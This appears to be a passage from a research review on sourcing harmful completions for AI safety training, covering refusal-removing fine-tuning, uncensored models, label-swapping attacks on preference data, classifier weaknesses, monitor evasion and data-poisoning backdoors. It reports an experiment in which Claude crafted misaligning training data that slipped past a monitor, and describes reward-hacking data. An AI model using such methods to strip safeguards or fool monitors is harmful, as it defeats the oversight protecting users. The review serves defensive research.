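A jailbreak has to work again for every answer, while a single round of fine-tuning can remove most of a model's refusals. In *SafeAligner* (2024), an early example of the fine-tuning approach, Huang, Zhao and colleagues collected 1,171 harmful queries from six public datasets and had GPT-4 write the safe responses. To produce the harmful ones, they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using data and a method from Shadow Alignment, a 2023 experiment in which only 100 harmful examples were enough to undo a model's refusals.

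The researchers filtered the results by hand and kept 628 queries, or 54%. They also checked that GPT-4's responses were safe, so some queries may have been dropped because of GPT-4's response rather than the fine-tuned model's. Among the remaining answers, safe responses average 15 to 21 tokens and harmful ones 184 to 272, depending on the category of harm, so a model trained to compare them could do well using length alone.

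Huang and colleagues avoided comparing the two directly. They trained one small model on the safe answers and another on the harmful ones, then used both to steer a third model as it wrote. Before a final rescaling, the score for each possible next token is

$$P = (1-\alpha)\,P_E + \alpha\,(P_S - P_I)$$

where $P_E$ is the probability from the model that needs protection, $P_S$ comes from the safe model, $P_I$ comes from the harmful one, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the protected model gives 0.6 to a token that would begin a burglary guide. If the safe model gives that token 0.1 and the harmful model 0.8, its score falls to −0.05. A token that begins a refusal, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.1, rises to 0.5.

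Across five kinds of jailbreak, this raised Qwen1.5-7B's average safety score from 1.83 to 4.24 on a scale from 1 to 5. A system protected this way has to keep running a model trained to misbehave, rather than only using harmful completions to train the finished model.

The method is circular because harmful examples are used to train the model that writes more of them. Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025) repeated this cycle twice in *BingoGuard* while building a classifier that grades the severity of harmful responses, from general remarks on a topic (level 1) to instructions that someone could act on (level 4). They considered jailbreaks unsuitable because an attacker has little control over how severe the answer will be.

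Yin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct on 300 harmful answers from existing safety datasets, then used it to answer 18,109 unsafe queries. Ordinary chat models rewrote the answers to fit each severity level, and people picked out 1,733 that matched. Yin and colleagues then fine-tuned new models on part of this set, each to write at one severity level. The final training data contains 16,722 labelled responses, along with queries and severity examples.

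The extra control seems to have helped with milder harm. On the team's own test, the classifier caught 75.2% of level 2 responses, compared with 69.9% for the best existing classifier. That test came from the same process as the training data, so the new classifier's 1.9-point lead on public benchmarks is a fairer comparison.

A circle of this kind can start with very little data. Three hundred examples led to answers for about 60 times as many queries, and a helpful-only model made with Ko and colleagues' recipe could start the circle without any collected harmful answers.

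The more practical worry is that a fine-tuned model copies its examples. Yin and colleagues found that models easily adapt to the style of the answers they learn from, and used this to control severity. A model would also copy any narrowness in the starting set. If the set contained only short, vague burglary guides, the next thousand guides would probably be short and vague too.

### Uncensored models from the public supply

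Downloading an uncensored model takes the least work, and the supply is growing. According to 10a Labs, producers released about 89 new original models a month until a new tool automated the process in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. But 41% of all the repositories it counted hold models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which are small enough to run on a good home computer but lack the knowledge of a large model, even with their refusals removed.

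Models labeled "uncensored" vary widely in how often they refuse. One commercial model reportedly refuses 2.2% of requests, while the smaller Dolphin model that Abu Shairah and colleagues tried to make safer was already refusing half the harmful prompts. A developer therefore has to check what an uncensored model writes, just as with a jailbroken one.

In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) had an uncensored model with 7 billion parameters write questions in ten categories of harm. They kept 50 questions per category and collected five answers to each. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 1,357 of the 2,500 answers (about 54%) as harmful, so filtering removed nearly half. Two people read 400 of the flagged answers and agreed that all of them were harmful. This suggests the filter let through few if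 any harmless answers, but it doesn't show how many harmful ones were removed.

Chu and colleagues also tested whether text from an uncensored model can substitute for text by real people. They took 200 harmful posts from the message board 4chan and had uncensored models rewrite them. The moderation tool still flagged 184 of the rewrites as harmful. The researchers then gave nine language models both versions of each post, together with nine harmless tasks such as translating or summarising it, and counted how many tasks led to a harmful response. Qwen3 gave harmful responses on an average of 4.91 tasks with the real posts and 4.97 with the rewrites. For all nine models, the two averages differed by less than 0.1.

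That is good evidence that the rewriting itself didn't change how models react. It is weaker evidence about answers an uncensored model invents from scratch, because each rewrite kept the meaning of a real post. The researchers also didn't check whether the text was accurate, and they used it to evaluate models, not to train them to refuse.

Their main experiment complicates premise 3, that aligned models rarely write harmful completions. In the translation task, the nine models gave a harmful response to about half the harmful texts on average. Yin and colleagues likewise got ordinary chat models to rewrite harmful answers at different levels of severity. An aligned model may refuse to write a burglary guide but still produce variations of an existing one. Developers might therefore need a non-refusing source only for a first draft. However, aligned models differ widely in how often they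 comply, and Llama 3 almost never did.

An uncensored model can also be the model being trained to refuse. *QA-LIGN* starts all its training runs from an uncensored Llama-3.1-8B and uses a fixed copy of it as the judge, because safety-trained models often decline to assess harmful material. Starting from an uncensored model solves the shortage of bad answers in RL, at least early in training. If half of the model's responses were harmful, the five sampled for each prompt would be all harmful or all harmless only about 6% of the time.

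Models with weak refusal training can leave a dataset short of refusals. Because the original version of Mistral-7B complied with so many harmful queries, *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training safety classifiers, had to add 5,200 synthetic safe responses. It prompted a Gemma model to vary these responses, so that some refuse outright while others explain the danger or offer a different kind of help.

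### When one kind of model writes each label

Many datasets for output classifiers use aligned models for the safe responses and non-refusing models for the harmful ones. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this teaches a classifier to treat the language of refusal as proof of safety. In WildGuardMix, for example, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labeled "unharmful".

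The researchers tested the idea by adding a short refusal to harmful responses and changing nothing else. For 37.7% of the harmful responses in one test, this switched the label given by WildGuard, the classifier trained on WildGuardMix, from harmful to unharmful. Adding unrelated or neutral sentences switched the label for only 0.7%. With two classifiers trained on data from *Aegis2.0*, adding a refusal changed the label about 5% of the time, hardly more often than adding neutral sentences. Those classifiers also differ from WildGuard in other ways, so the more varied safe responses may not explain the whole difference.

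This is the same style problem that mixed-source preference pairs have, and better filtering can make it worse. Chu and colleagues saw models apologise, say they couldn't help, and then supply harmful content. A developer collecting clean examples of compliance might discard such answers as failed attempts, but they would be useful for training an output classifier because they show that a response can be worded as a refusal and still be harmful. Jailbroken aligned models seem more likely to produce them than uncensored models, which tend to apologise less.

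Feng and colleagues also reduced the error without new data, by finding and suppressing a small set of components inside each classifier. The share of changed verdicts fell from 16.4% to 3.4% on average across seven classifiers, with little effect on how well they recognised real refusals.

### Answers that comply but don't help

A safety classifier's label doesn't show whether an answer does what the user asked. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that a response can be full of toxic language without answering the request, while a harmful answer can be calm and neutral. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) finds that elaborate attacks often make a model drift from the original question, so evaluations that look only for harmful content overestimate how well the attacks work.

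A rejected answer that strays from the request could damage a preference pair more than a clumsily written one. If the request is for a burglary guide and the rejected answer is a violent short story, the model learns to prefer a refusal over a violent story and may learn little about burglary guides. The classifier check in Chae and colleagues' pipeline would catch this only if the classifier compared the answer with the request.

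Accuracy is harder to measure, because few people can tell a working weapon design from a useless one. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or fine-tuned Llama models to decline questions on mathematics or biology, jailbroke them, and marked the results. The "tax" is the share of accuracy lost:

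$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the refusals} - \text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{accuracy without the refusals}}$$

The jailbroken accuracy is measured only on prompts that got an answer, so refusals don't lower it. The baseline model never learned to refuse these questions, so this is close to comparing a jailbroken model with a helpful-only one.

Under the worst attack, Llama-3.1-70B lost 91% of its accuracy on school mathematics, which would take it from its normal 93.9% of questions right to about 8%. Other attacks barely reduced accuracy, and an attack's success at getting answers didn't predict whether the answers were right. The table of RAAI results might lead a developer to pick the attack with the highest success rate, but doing so could produce thousands of fluent, confident mistakes.

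Fine-tuning largely preserved accuracy in these tests, whereas in Ko and colleagues' work a model fine-tuned on harmful data lost most of its score in school mathematics. The training data probably explains the difference. Nikolić and colleagues fine-tuned on correct answers in the subject they were testing, which is about the best case for preserving accuracy. Fine-tuning on a few hundred crude harmful answers should give a result closer to Ko and colleagues'.

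Newer models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models, using harmless biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6, allowed to reason at length, lost 7.7%. Under the strongest attack, Opus lost only 2%. Accuracy fell more on questions that needed reasoning than on questions that needed only recall.

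Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from a more capable model, even one with 405 billion parameters. Their most damaging attacks used another model to reword the request, which can lose part of the question no matter how capable the target model is. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates and reported the best result from ten ways of asking for each attack. A developer who tried only one way would see larger losses.

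Both sets of tests mostly use short questions with one right answer. Writing a burglary guide or working malware takes many steps, and an early error can spoil the rest. Zhu and colleagues ran a preliminary test on a longer task, with a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 acting as an agent. Adding jailbreaks to its instructions cut its performance by 40% on average. This model had little or no reluctance to help, so the jailbreaks presumably lowered its performance by distracting it.

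These losses probably matter less for preference pairs than for research on how much an unguarded model could help a criminal, because jailbroken answers would make the model look less dangerous than it is. Nikolić and colleagues therefore ask the leading developers to give researchers access to versions of their models without refusal training.

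## What the dependence costs

Researchers can now produce harmful completions by the thousand, and anyone who obtains them can use them to train a model to comply with harmful requests. Text from a model that doesn't refuse can also damage a model trained on it, in ways that a filter may miss. A few companies own the best sources, so outside researchers have to use weaker ones.

### Turning safety data round

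A preference pair records which response is better but not why, so swapping the two labels reverses the training. Write $m$ for the quantity that DPO passes to the logistic function:

$$m = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\text{refusal}\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(\text{refusal}\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\text{harmful}\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(\text{harmful}\mid x)}$$

The loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$ with the original labels and $-\log\sigma(-m)$ with swapped labels. In the burglary example, training had brought $m$ to 1 and the loss down to 0.313. Swapping the labels at that point, while keeping the same prompts, responses and software, raises the loss to 1.313, and each later update makes [harmful answer] more likely and the refusal less likely.

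Someone could also ignore the comparison and train a model to imitate the rejected responses. In *Overriding Safety Protections of Open-Source Models*, Kumar (2024) used free online hardware to fine-tune two copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a public safety dataset with 4,950 prompts. One copy was trained on the rejected responses and the other on the chosen ones. Each answered 320 questions from HarmBench, and a safety classifier sorted the answers.

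| Model | Unsafe answers, of 320 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 131 | 40.9% |
| Fine-tuned on the rejected responses | 301 | 94.1% |
| Fine-tuned on the chosen responses | 22 | 6.9% |

These shares come from the counts in the paper, but Kumar reports two of them differently. The first is given as 59.06%, which is the share of safe answers (189 of 320), so that model's two counts may be swapped in the paper. The last is given as 7.38%, which is 22 divided by the 298 safe answers instead of by all 320. Training on the same file with the same settings made one copy much safer and the other much more dangerous. The starting rate is surprisingly high on either figure, since Chae and colleagues got harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B only about 2% of the time, but the two rates aren't comparable because Chae and colleagues used different prompts and a different judge, and Kumar used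 a compressed version of the model.

The copy trained on harmful answers also became easier to mislead. When a false statement came before a trivia question, the original model answered 49.2% correctly, the safer copy 44.4%, and the harmful copy 29.1%. This is another reason to doubt the accuracy of text from a model fine-tuned not to refuse.

An earlier experiment showed how little data such an attack needs. In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) removed the refusals of eight chat models from five organisations, including Llama 2 and Falcon, with 100 harmful question-answer pairs and about an hour on one GPU. The models also complied with requests about illegal activity, hate speech and malware, although the pairs covered none of these topics. The pairs were in English, but the effect carried over to French and Chinese. The researchers estimated that the safety training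 they undid had used about 100,000 examples.

GPT-4 wrote the questions for *Shadow Alignment*, and an older OpenAI model with weaker safeguards wrote the answers. Many publicly available safety datasets divide the work similarly. Yang and colleagues attacked assistants instead of base models partly because assistants already follow instructions, which makes them more useful to a criminal once their refusals are gone.

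These results weaken the case for keeping ordinary harmful completions secret. The answers in Yang and colleagues' data average about 170 words, so one person writing 500 words an hour could produce 100 of them in about 34 hours. Someone who only wants a model that doesn't refuse doesn't need the data, because thousands of such models are free to download. Secrecy matters more when the answers contain expert knowledge, since a reader could misuse the text without training a model.

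### Keeping refusals through harmful fine-tuning

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data while the company runs the training. A malicious customer could upload harmful pairs to such a service. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, propose a defence for this case, called SAFEHOLD, which doesn't try to find the harmful examples. The company instead adds two terms to the customer's training loss:

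$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{user} + 0.6\,\mathcal{L}_{anchor} + 1.0\,\mathcal{L}_{refusal}$$

Both extra terms use the same eight harmful prompts, which the company chooses beforehand. The first term, $\mathcal{L}_{anchor}$, measures how far the model's probabilities for the first token of its response have moved from the original model's. For one prompt it is

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

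where $p$ is the current probability of each possible token $v$ and $q$ is the original one. Suppose the original model opens with "I'm sorry" 90% of the time and with "Sure" the other 10%, treating each as one token. If fine-tuning reverses those figures, $D$ rises from 0 to 1.76. The second term, $\mathcal{L}_{refusal}$, is ordinary imitation of one fixed refusal, from its first word to its last.

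The researchers fine-tuned five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful pairs and tested them on requests for harmful code. The table gives averages over the five models, including versions of the defence with parts left out.

| Training on the harmful pairs | Harmful requests fulfilled | Ordinary coding tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 52.0% | 42.0% |
| No defence | 95.1% | 38.2% |
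| Anchor term only | 71.9% | 36.7% |
| Anchor term and first token of the refusal | 61.7% | 41.7% |
| Refusal term only | 43.3% | 40.7% |
| Both terms in full (SAFEHOLD) | 23.0% | 48.4% |

The best of five rival defences left the rate at 47.4%. With SAFEHOLD, the models refused more harmful requests than they had before the attack, so the method added some new refusals as well as preserving the existing ones. They also refused 2.7% of harmless prompts, slightly fewer than the original models' 4.3%.

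Protecting only the start of the response worked badly, which fits the older finding that refusals can depend on just the first few tokens. Tian and colleagues separately tested a Qwen model after harmful fine-tuning and looked at 32 requests where it put at least a 90% probability on opening with a refusal. For 22 of them, the model began by refusing but then supplied harmful content. The knowledge behind the refusals seems to survive the attack. In three of the attacked models, simple probes could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, even though those models complied with at least 96% of the harmful requests in one test.

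The result depends heavily on the weight of the refusal term. Halving the weight raises the average harmful compliance rate to about 49%, and doubling it raises the rate to about 38%. A company with a different model might have more trouble finding the best value. SAFEHOLD also works only where the company controls the training, because someone who downloads an open model can leave out the extra terms.

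For refusal training, the company supplies eight harmful prompts and one refusal, but no harmful answers. The researchers still needed harmful answers to simulate an attack, and they took their 300 pairs from the dataset Kumar had used. Developers can therefore run a defence without harmful completions, but they need some to test whether it works.

### Damage that a filter misses

Developers usually screen training data before they use it, but harmful completions are harder to screen than most training data because much of the text is supposed to look bad. Screening has to catch the text that teaches something the developer didn't intend, such as the broad misalignment that some helpful-only models developed from compliance training.

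In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a screen could catch such text when a capable model was trying to get past it. They had Claude produce fine-tuning examples that would misalign a small experimental model, and let it practise against a monitor much like Anthropic's own. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play.

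The experiment shows that unsafe data can pass a monitor, which matters most when the developer has reason to distrust the source of the text. It doesn't show that harmful completions from a helpful-only model usually contain hidden dangers. The researchers call the game deliberately one-sided, since ordinary data isn't written by someone with unlimited practice against the monitor, and Anthropic also relies on other defences. Anthropic can use the examples that got through to improve its monitors.

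Checking what a batch of data does to a model, instead of reading it, may not be enough either. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that bad data with almost no effect by itself can create a backdoor once a developer adds good data. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger.

Their clearest example is harmless. A small Qwen model, told to speak only German, wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, but text like this can carry traces of the model that wrote it. A second copy of the model, trained on the lists, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never did so for anyone else.

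They explain this with a simple statistical model. In the first batch, the name and the number task always appear together, so training can't tell which of them goes with German, and it tends to attribute the German to the task. The added lists show the same task without either the name or the German, which leaves the name as the likely cause. The model predicts that with the trigger present, the student shows this fraction of the original behaviour:

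$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of bad and clean examples, and $q$ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean tasks match the bad ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ set how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 bad examples alone give $L = 0.03$. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises $L$ to 0.76, while adding the same number of unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03. The researchers picked the constants, so the close match between 0.76 and the measured 72% isn't independent support for the theory.

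Misalignment followed the same pattern, though more weakly. The bad data was a set of tasks in which an assistant exploits the way its work is graded. The examples also used inoculation prompting, which means asking for the bad behaviour during training so that the model connects it with the request. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that when a model was trained on examples of cheating in coding tests, with prompts that asked for cheating, it didn't learn to cheat. The technique looks like a good way to use harmful text safely.

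In Clarke and colleagues' test, a model trained only on such examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time when the inoculation prompt was present, not far above the untrained model's 4.3%. When the total number of examples was the same but only a fifth were bad, the rate was 15.7%. Under an ordinary prompt, the rate stayed near its starting level, so a normal safety test would probably have missed the change. Replacing the matching clean data with general instructions gave a rate of 9.7%, and replacing it with school mathematics gave 6.0%.

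Developers routinely create the conditions for this effect by mixing safety data, which often has its own source and format, into much larger sets of ordinary data. However, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned only two small language models, on data they built for the purpose. They also didn't test preference pairs, in which training pushes the model away from the harmful text. The danger seems greater for text a model imitates, such as the harmless answers that Anthropic's helpful-only model wrote for its classifiers.

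This may conflict with the advice on style. A close relative of the student is an attractive source for a preference pair because both answers then have similar wording. But earlier work found that hidden traits pass through unrelated text only when the source and the student start from the same model. If this also holds for safety data, the source that best removes stylistic cues could also be the most likely to pass on unwanted traits. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing templates and tags that reveal which model wrote a text before mixing data from several models, but they haven't tested this.

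A downloaded model can also carry a backdoor. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) count over 9,000 models on HuggingFace whose names indicate that their refusals have been removed. Individuals uploaded most of them, some have had millions of downloads, and safety researchers use some of them. These models' weights always differ from the originals', so a difference alone doesn't reveal tampering. When Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by adjusting their activations, a direction that didn't rely on knowing the trigger worked no better than random ones.

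The risk depends on how the uncensored model is used. A backdoor in a model that only writes rejected answers might never activate, and people or classifiers can check the answers. A backdoor in a model that judges answers could distort scores throughout training. When a developer trains an uncensored model to refuse, as *QA-LIGN* did, any backdoor is already in the weights of the final product.

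### Who can get the text

A company can make a helpful-only version of its strongest model before it adds refusals. Outsiders can remove a model's refusals only if its developer has released the weights. FAR.AI's *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025) describes free software for removing refusals from open models and measuring the result. Its training software handles models of up to 70 billion parameters, a size too large for many university groups to work with comfortably.

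The tests multiplied a model's accuracy on questions about dangerous chemistry by the share of dangerous requests it fulfilled. For example, a hypothetical model that answers 80% of the questions correctly and fulfills 5% of the requests scores 0.04, but would score 0.72 if it fulfilled 90%. Across Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the score without safeguards rose with size, so small models are a poor guide to what a large one could reveal. Outsiders who can't get an unrestricted version of a leading model can't measure its score without safeguards or fully check the developer's measurements.

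Laboratories have begun to give some outsiders access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, worked under the older arrangement. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* was based solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to block publication or remove any part of the review, but it removed nothing.

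Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Six of METR's staff now work in Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) says it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each of the two firms expects to spend at least $1 billion over five years building up this kind of evaluation. It also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see, and no settled way to pay for independent evaluation.

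This is a large change for the people it covers, but it exists to check Anthropic's models and safety practices, not to write training data. A university group that needs 5,000 harmful completions for its own experiment is in much the same position as before.

Some harmful text is public, but companies have mostly kept private the helpful-only models that can produce it. Anthropic released its crowdworkers' conversations, and the dataset that Kumar used is also public, including its rejected answers. Anthropic says it keeps some safety information private because the information could help malicious people and because details of computing and training are commercially sensitive. Only the first reason concerns public safety, and an outsider can't easily tell which reason is behind a particular decision.

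Researchers who publish ways of removing safeguards argue that openness leads to better defences. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* points to image recognition, where a standard set of attacks gave researchers a common test and led them to build more robust systems. That argument is good for software that measures a known weakness, but less convincing for a collection of accurate answers about weapons, because a better defence in the next model doesn't make published instructions any less useful.

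### Text that nobody should write

For some subjects, no source of harmful completions is acceptable. Yang and colleagues left child sexual abuse out of their data entirely, and in some countries even written material of this kind is illegal. Working instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands of people may be legal to write, but a single leak could be disastrous. For these subjects, developers have to rely on harmful prompts paired with refusals, a judge given a written policy, and classifiers that check requests. They can also remove dangerous material from the pretraining data. Beyond that, they have to hope that what a model learns from harmful answers on milder subjects carries over. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues' models resisted attacks on topics absent from their preference data, which gives some reason to expect this. But a developer can't fully test an output classifier on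 text that nobody may produce, so its failure rate would be least certain for the most dangerous subjects.

### Proposed remedies

The access that Nikolić and colleagues ask for would let a vetted researcher get fluent answers from a strong helpful-only model and test a company's claims about what its safeguards prevent. The company could record every request and keep the weights on its own servers, so it wouldn't have to hand over a copy that someone might steal.

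The main objection is that the company would choose its own critics. It could turn down a researcher whose last paper embarrassed it, or end the access later. The new terms for METR reduce this problem by removing the veto, but they cover only six people. An independent body could vet a wider group, if someone paid for it. Stolen credentials for these accounts would also be more valuable than those for ordinary accounts. Helpful-only models have faults too, so researchers would still have to check the text.

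Alternatively, an aligned model could comply when the company has verified that the user is a researcher. In the earlier example, one misuse does 999 times as much harm as an honest use does good. If one requester in 100 is malicious, complying does about 9 units of net harm per request, where one unit is the benefit of helping an honest user. If vetting cuts the malicious share to one in 10,000, complying does about 0.9 units of net good per request.

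Recent models already refuse far less safety research than those of late 2025, so part of this remedy may arrive without special arrangements, though not the part that involves writing harmful completions. A model that complies when it receives a signal also has something like a deliberate backdoor, and the signal may work less precisely than its designers intend. In Clarke and colleagues' misalignment test, a prompt that only resembled the trigger raised the rate of misaligned answers to about 10%, compared with 15.7% for the real trigger. If compliance in research settings spread the same way, an attacker might get some of that compliance by imitating the setting. Keeping two models and letting an ordinary login system choose between them would avoid that problem, but would require maintaining a helpful-only model.

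A shared dataset would spare researchers from repeatedly generating the same harmful text. Its owner could require people to apply before downloading it. Everyone could compare methods on the same examples, and the owner could afford to have experts check the answers. Fewer people would have to read distressing text.

But restricting access has to work every time, because nobody can recall a file after it leaks. A set the size of BeaverTails has around 55,000 harmful answers, and Yang and colleagues' attack needed 100, less than 0.2% of them. For mild subjects, public alternatives already make restrictions almost pointless, and they would mostly inconvenience students and researchers without well-known employers. Restrictions make more sense for expert material, but even there, a fixed dataset goes out of date as models improve, its answers won't match a new model's style, and a hidden flaw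 would reach everyone who trained on it.

Developers could instead use methods that need no written harmful answers. SFT on refusals, deliberative alignment and safe-completions avoid a stockpile that someone could reverse or steal, and SAFEHOLD needs only eight prompts. Developers can delete any bad answers the model produces during training.

Better methods may also reduce how much data a developer needs. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI systems that propose a training method, try it and improve it over many rounds. One of them, Claude Sonnet 5, trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples and brought its scores close to those of the released model. Published recipes for open models use hundreds or thousands of times as much alignment data. The comparison covers only ten known failures, so it doesn't show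 that 2,400 examples would be enough for alignment as a whole. Still, a sensitive dataset of that size would be much easier to inspect and guard. One person could read it in 40 hours, at a minute per example.

Training refusals without written harmful answers is the safest way to address the risk from the text itself, but it relies more on judges, and developers would still need harmful answers to build and test output classifiers. It also doesn't help outsiders find out what a leading model could do without its refusals.
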